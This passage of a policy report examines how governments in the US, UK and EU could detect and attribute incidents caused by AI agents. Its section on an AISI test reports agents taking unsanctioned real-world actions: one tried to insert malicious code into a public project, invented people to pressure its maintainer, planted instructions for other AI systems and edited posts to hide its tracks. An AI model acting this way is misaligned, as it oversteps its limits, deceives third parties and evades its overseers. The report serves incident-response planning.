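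In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test reports. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre, and by November its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others expect the change to bring the centre more money and influence. The critics' worry seems to matter more for attribution, because a foreign government would have less reason to trust a finding that cleared an American company. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law.

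Other agencies investigate intrusions. The FBI leads criminal investigations of hacking, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has some of the government's best technical staff, including those at its AI Security Center. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, protects federal networks and advises the companies that run critical infrastructure. In June, Horizon reported that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

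An executive order and a presidential memorandum gave several of these bodies new AI work in June. For example, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based partly on how well they can hack, and the Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws. None of the tasks Horizon lists involves tracing an incident to a model or account. The federal personnel office is supposed to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts, which may be the most useful of these measures in an emergency.

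### What the "AI Force" is meant to do

On 19 September, Trump announced an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026). *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry* (Graham, 2026) quotes him as promising to help AI grow but also to "be looking for BAD".

A task force of four senior officials, now called the Super Intelligence Force, emerged in October. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its members as Clayton, the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

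The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its recommendations will reportedly cover how companies report AI incidents and how the government responds (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).

Michael is also supposed to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders said they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification", but they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. They may rely on pressure instead. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael threatened to use export controls against uncooperative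 companies.

A reporting system could speed up the response to incidents that developers have already found. The task force's first case seems to have been one of these, since it concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The system could help when a developer doesn't know it is involved, as with OpenAI in July, only if it also passed indicators of compromise from victims to developers, and nobody has announced that it will.

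### Guidance and exercises

Under the White House's AI Action Plan, NIST is to work with the AI and security industries so that incident response teams have standards, response frameworks and technical capabilities that cover AI. Those capabilities include "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to a victim's site.

NIST held a workshop to start on this on 14 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. American officials were still deciding what guidance to write, and Raunak and Cihon asked the participants whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from others. They proposed two lines of work. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems. The other would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, especially where they threaten national security or public safety, so it would cover cases like the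 Hugging Face intrusion.

The 2024 In-Q-Tel guidebook that Brennen presented at the workshop is more practical. It lists nine topics that an organisation's policy should settle in advance, including who makes decisions, how to triage an incident and how to keep a chain of custody for systems and data. In-Q-Tel also runs 60-minute role-playing exercises. In one, a data scientist finds bias in a deepfake detector that officials are using to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences.

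This prepares an organisation well for a failure of its own AI system, but it is less helpful to the duty officer, who doesn't know which system to examine.

CISA ran two tabletop exercises with AI companies and other agencies in 2024, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. The playbook's definition of an incident, which Raunak and Cihon quote, covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them. The theft of a model clearly fits this definition, but an AI agent's break-in to a hospital's ordinary computers probably doesn't.

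### Britain and the EU

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps victims of serious cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) says the two are now working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warns that a major one could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding will require new expertise and capabilities, which implies that Britain doesn't have them yet.

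The government is also considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks says a duty to report will achieve little unless somebody monitors agents as they run. She cites an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, an intrusion that took months to detect and disclose. Her company sells security monitoring, but Claude broke into organisations without anyone noticing, which supports her point.

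AISI's access to models depends partly on the US government. The Trump administration had blocked testing organisations outside the United States from using the latest models, and Britain's AI minister confirmed only in October that AISI had resumed testing them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If AISI wants to use these models to identify the source of an attack, it should store samples of their output while it has access.

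The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers over developers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, whereas CAISI and AISI rely on voluntary cooperation. The AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom work on policy. It receives reports of serious incidents but has no emergency desk like those of national cyber teams. Its powers are meant for checking compliance with the act, so it's unclear how far it could use them to find one customer's account.

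### A test of AISI on its own systems

In July 2026, AISI had to investigate its own agents after some of them took action against real people and organisations on the internet. The agents were attempting a hacking challenge, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

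This was an easier problem than most governments will face, because AISI had started every run itself and so knew the model and operator and had the full transcripts. The results show which parts of an investigation remain difficult even with that information.

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Detection | The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from |
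| Containment | AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert |
| Reconstruction | Automated scans and expert readers found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs |
| Explanation | AISI identified contributing factors but couldn't say when the agents understood that their targets were real |

AISI contained the incident quickly but detected it late. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and an agent that hadn't used Tor might have continued longer.

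Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The other two came from one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models misbehave, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the software platform GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

Explaining the behaviour was the hardest part. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI's technical report lists five possible factors, including open internet access and the lack of explicit rules on how the agents could use it. AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, so that the agent believed it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI says it has mixed evidence on whether the agents thought the scenario was fictional. It planned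 to bring in METR for an independent review and to search its older tests for similar behaviour.

The maintainer would have had very little chance of tracing the agent to AISI. The identities were fake, and when someone publicly challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. GitHub learned from AISI that its tests were responsible. A victim should save copies of suspicious posts and messages immediately, since an agent may rewrite them within minutes.

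### What attribution requires

The right-hand column of the table lists what no government appears to have announced. Some of it may exist in secret.

| What responders need | What exists | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| People on call | Cyber emergency teams and police | AI specialists on the same rota |
| Authenticated contacts at each developer | Working relationships between institutes and developers | Incident contacts that both sides have tested, day and night |
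| Authority to obtain logs | Warrants and other court orders; the AI Office's powers over developers | Such powers at CAISSI or AISI; a quick route to hosts in uncooperative countries |
| A reference collection of models and outputs | Transcripts from past evaluations | A collection made for attribution, which grows with every new model |
| Tested fingerprinting tools | Research prototypes | Error rates on material from real incidents |
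| Secure evidence storage | Police evidence systems and classified networks | Agreed rules for storing and sharing developers' transcripts |
| A capable model on their own machines | Open-weight models; frontier models on classified systems at American national laboratories | A model that responders have already tested on forensic work |

Several of these gaps would be cheap to fill. Criminals have posed as police to trick technology companies into handing over customers' data, so a developer has reason to distrust an urgent call from someone claiming to be an official. To make such calls easier to verify, officials and developers could exchange names, phone numbers and signing keys in advance and test them every few months.

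A basic reference collection wouldn't cost much either. Sampling 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens from each of 50 models would cost $750 at $15 per million tokens. Records of agents at work would cost far more. The collection would also lack unreleased models unless developers contributed samples.

Trust between officials and developers is harder to build. On 12 June, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying a narrow jailbreak had triggered it, and restored access on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls this a "pickup game" in which the two sides lacked a shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went along. Developers who expect to be punished for what they disclose may have their lawyers answer an officer's first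 call.

### A model that will read the evidence

Hugging Face ran into the last gap in the table during its investigation. It wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

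Hugging Face then used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready before an incident. It has told commercial providers about the problem but doesn't want them to drop their safeguards.

Governments may be able to use models for forensic work with the developers' hacking filters switched off, an option Hugging Face lacked. AISI has this access as a trusted tester, and a similar agreement could cover forensics. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, investigators would have to send their evidence there, which would be a problem when that developer is a suspect. Investigators therefore need a model they can run on their own servers, even if they have such an agreement.

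Investigators should run a forensic model without internet access. In AISI's incident, an agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. A forensic model could find similar instructions in an attacker's logs and follow them. Investigators should also test the model on old incidents whose answers they know, and check its important findings against the original records.

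### Are existing cyber investigators enough?

Ordinary security methods might be enough for AI incidents. The Hugging Face case is good evidence of this, since investigators solved it using ordinary indicators of compromise. General security monitoring also caught AISI's agents.

Governments therefore don't need a new profession to do most of this work. But ordinary cyber investigators would struggle with some of it. They may not know that a developer should search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts, or that a model's statements about its own identity are unreliable. They would also need experience with models to read transcripts and to rerun an incident to see whether it could happen again.

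Cyber investigators also don't normally deal with biological threats. Hersman points out that governments and AI companies have reasonably well-developed ways to share unclassified information about cyberattacks, but no established ones for biological risks, where much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified. The fake grandchildren case would probably go to a fraud team, which may have no contacts at AI companies.

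### Institute, cyber agency or private firm

An AI institute already has evaluators, access to models and some of the developers' trust, but it can't compel a host to produce logs. It might also hesitate to accuse a company whose cooperation it needs for its next evaluation. The institute may itself be the source of an incident, as AISI was, and then somebody else has to investigate.

A cyber agency has people on call, secure systems and experience with victims. It can work with police, who have the legal powers. If the agency belongs to an intelligence service, secrecy may make its evidence hard to use in court. It would also have to compete with AI developers for specialists. Horizon has started a fellowship to place AI specialists in American federal offices quickly because of what it calls an urgent shortage.

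Private firms are the quickest to hire. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI used CrowdStrike. But these firms see only what their clients show them, and they may hope to work for the same developers again. Independent evaluators have fewer such conflicts, but there are few of them. Within about three months of the Hugging Face intrusion, METR had examined OpenAI's agents, agreed to review Anthropic's incidents and started discussing a review with AISI.

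The best arrangement is probably to put the emergency desk in the cyber agency, with a few specialists from the AI institute on its rota. The institute would maintain the reference collection and the fingerprinting tools, and the government would sign contracts with private firms and evaluators before it needs them. Britain's pairing of the NCSC and AISI comes closest to this. In the United States, CISA, the FBI and CAISI would have to agree on which of them takes incident reports, while two of the three lack permanent leaders.

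Several American proposals focus on that connection. Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre, where the government and developers would share what they know about threats. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have officials plan how to work with developers and computing providers in an acute national security crisis, and look for gaps in their own authority and staff.

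The main idea of the forum proposal on the first 72 hours after an incident is that experts should establish what happened and accountable officials should decide how to respond.

- At first, the developer preserves its logs, records the exact model version and pauses the affected access where possible. An independent evaluator gets secure access to the evidence. The developer's preliminary report ranks the possible explanations, states how confident it is in each and records any disagreement.
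- More experts then assess whether the behaviour is reproducible and how far it could spread. Officials decide whether to halt access to the model or warn other developers.
- By the third day, officials tell the public what they have paused, who is investigating and when to expect an update. If another country may be involved, they use an existing technical channel to it before making any public attribution.

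The division of work is sensible, and it would have given outsiders access to OpenAI's evidence sooner than METR's arrival nine days after 20 July. But the proposed process starts only once a developer knows it has an incident. It needs an earlier step in which the emergency desk sends the victim's indicators to every likely developer and host.

Governments could rehearse that step with the kind of tabletop exercise that CISA and In-Q-Tel already run. The organisers would release a harmless agent on a practice network, give the responders only the victim's logs, and time how long they took to reach the right person at the right company. The exercise would preferably start outside office hours, such as on a Saturday night.
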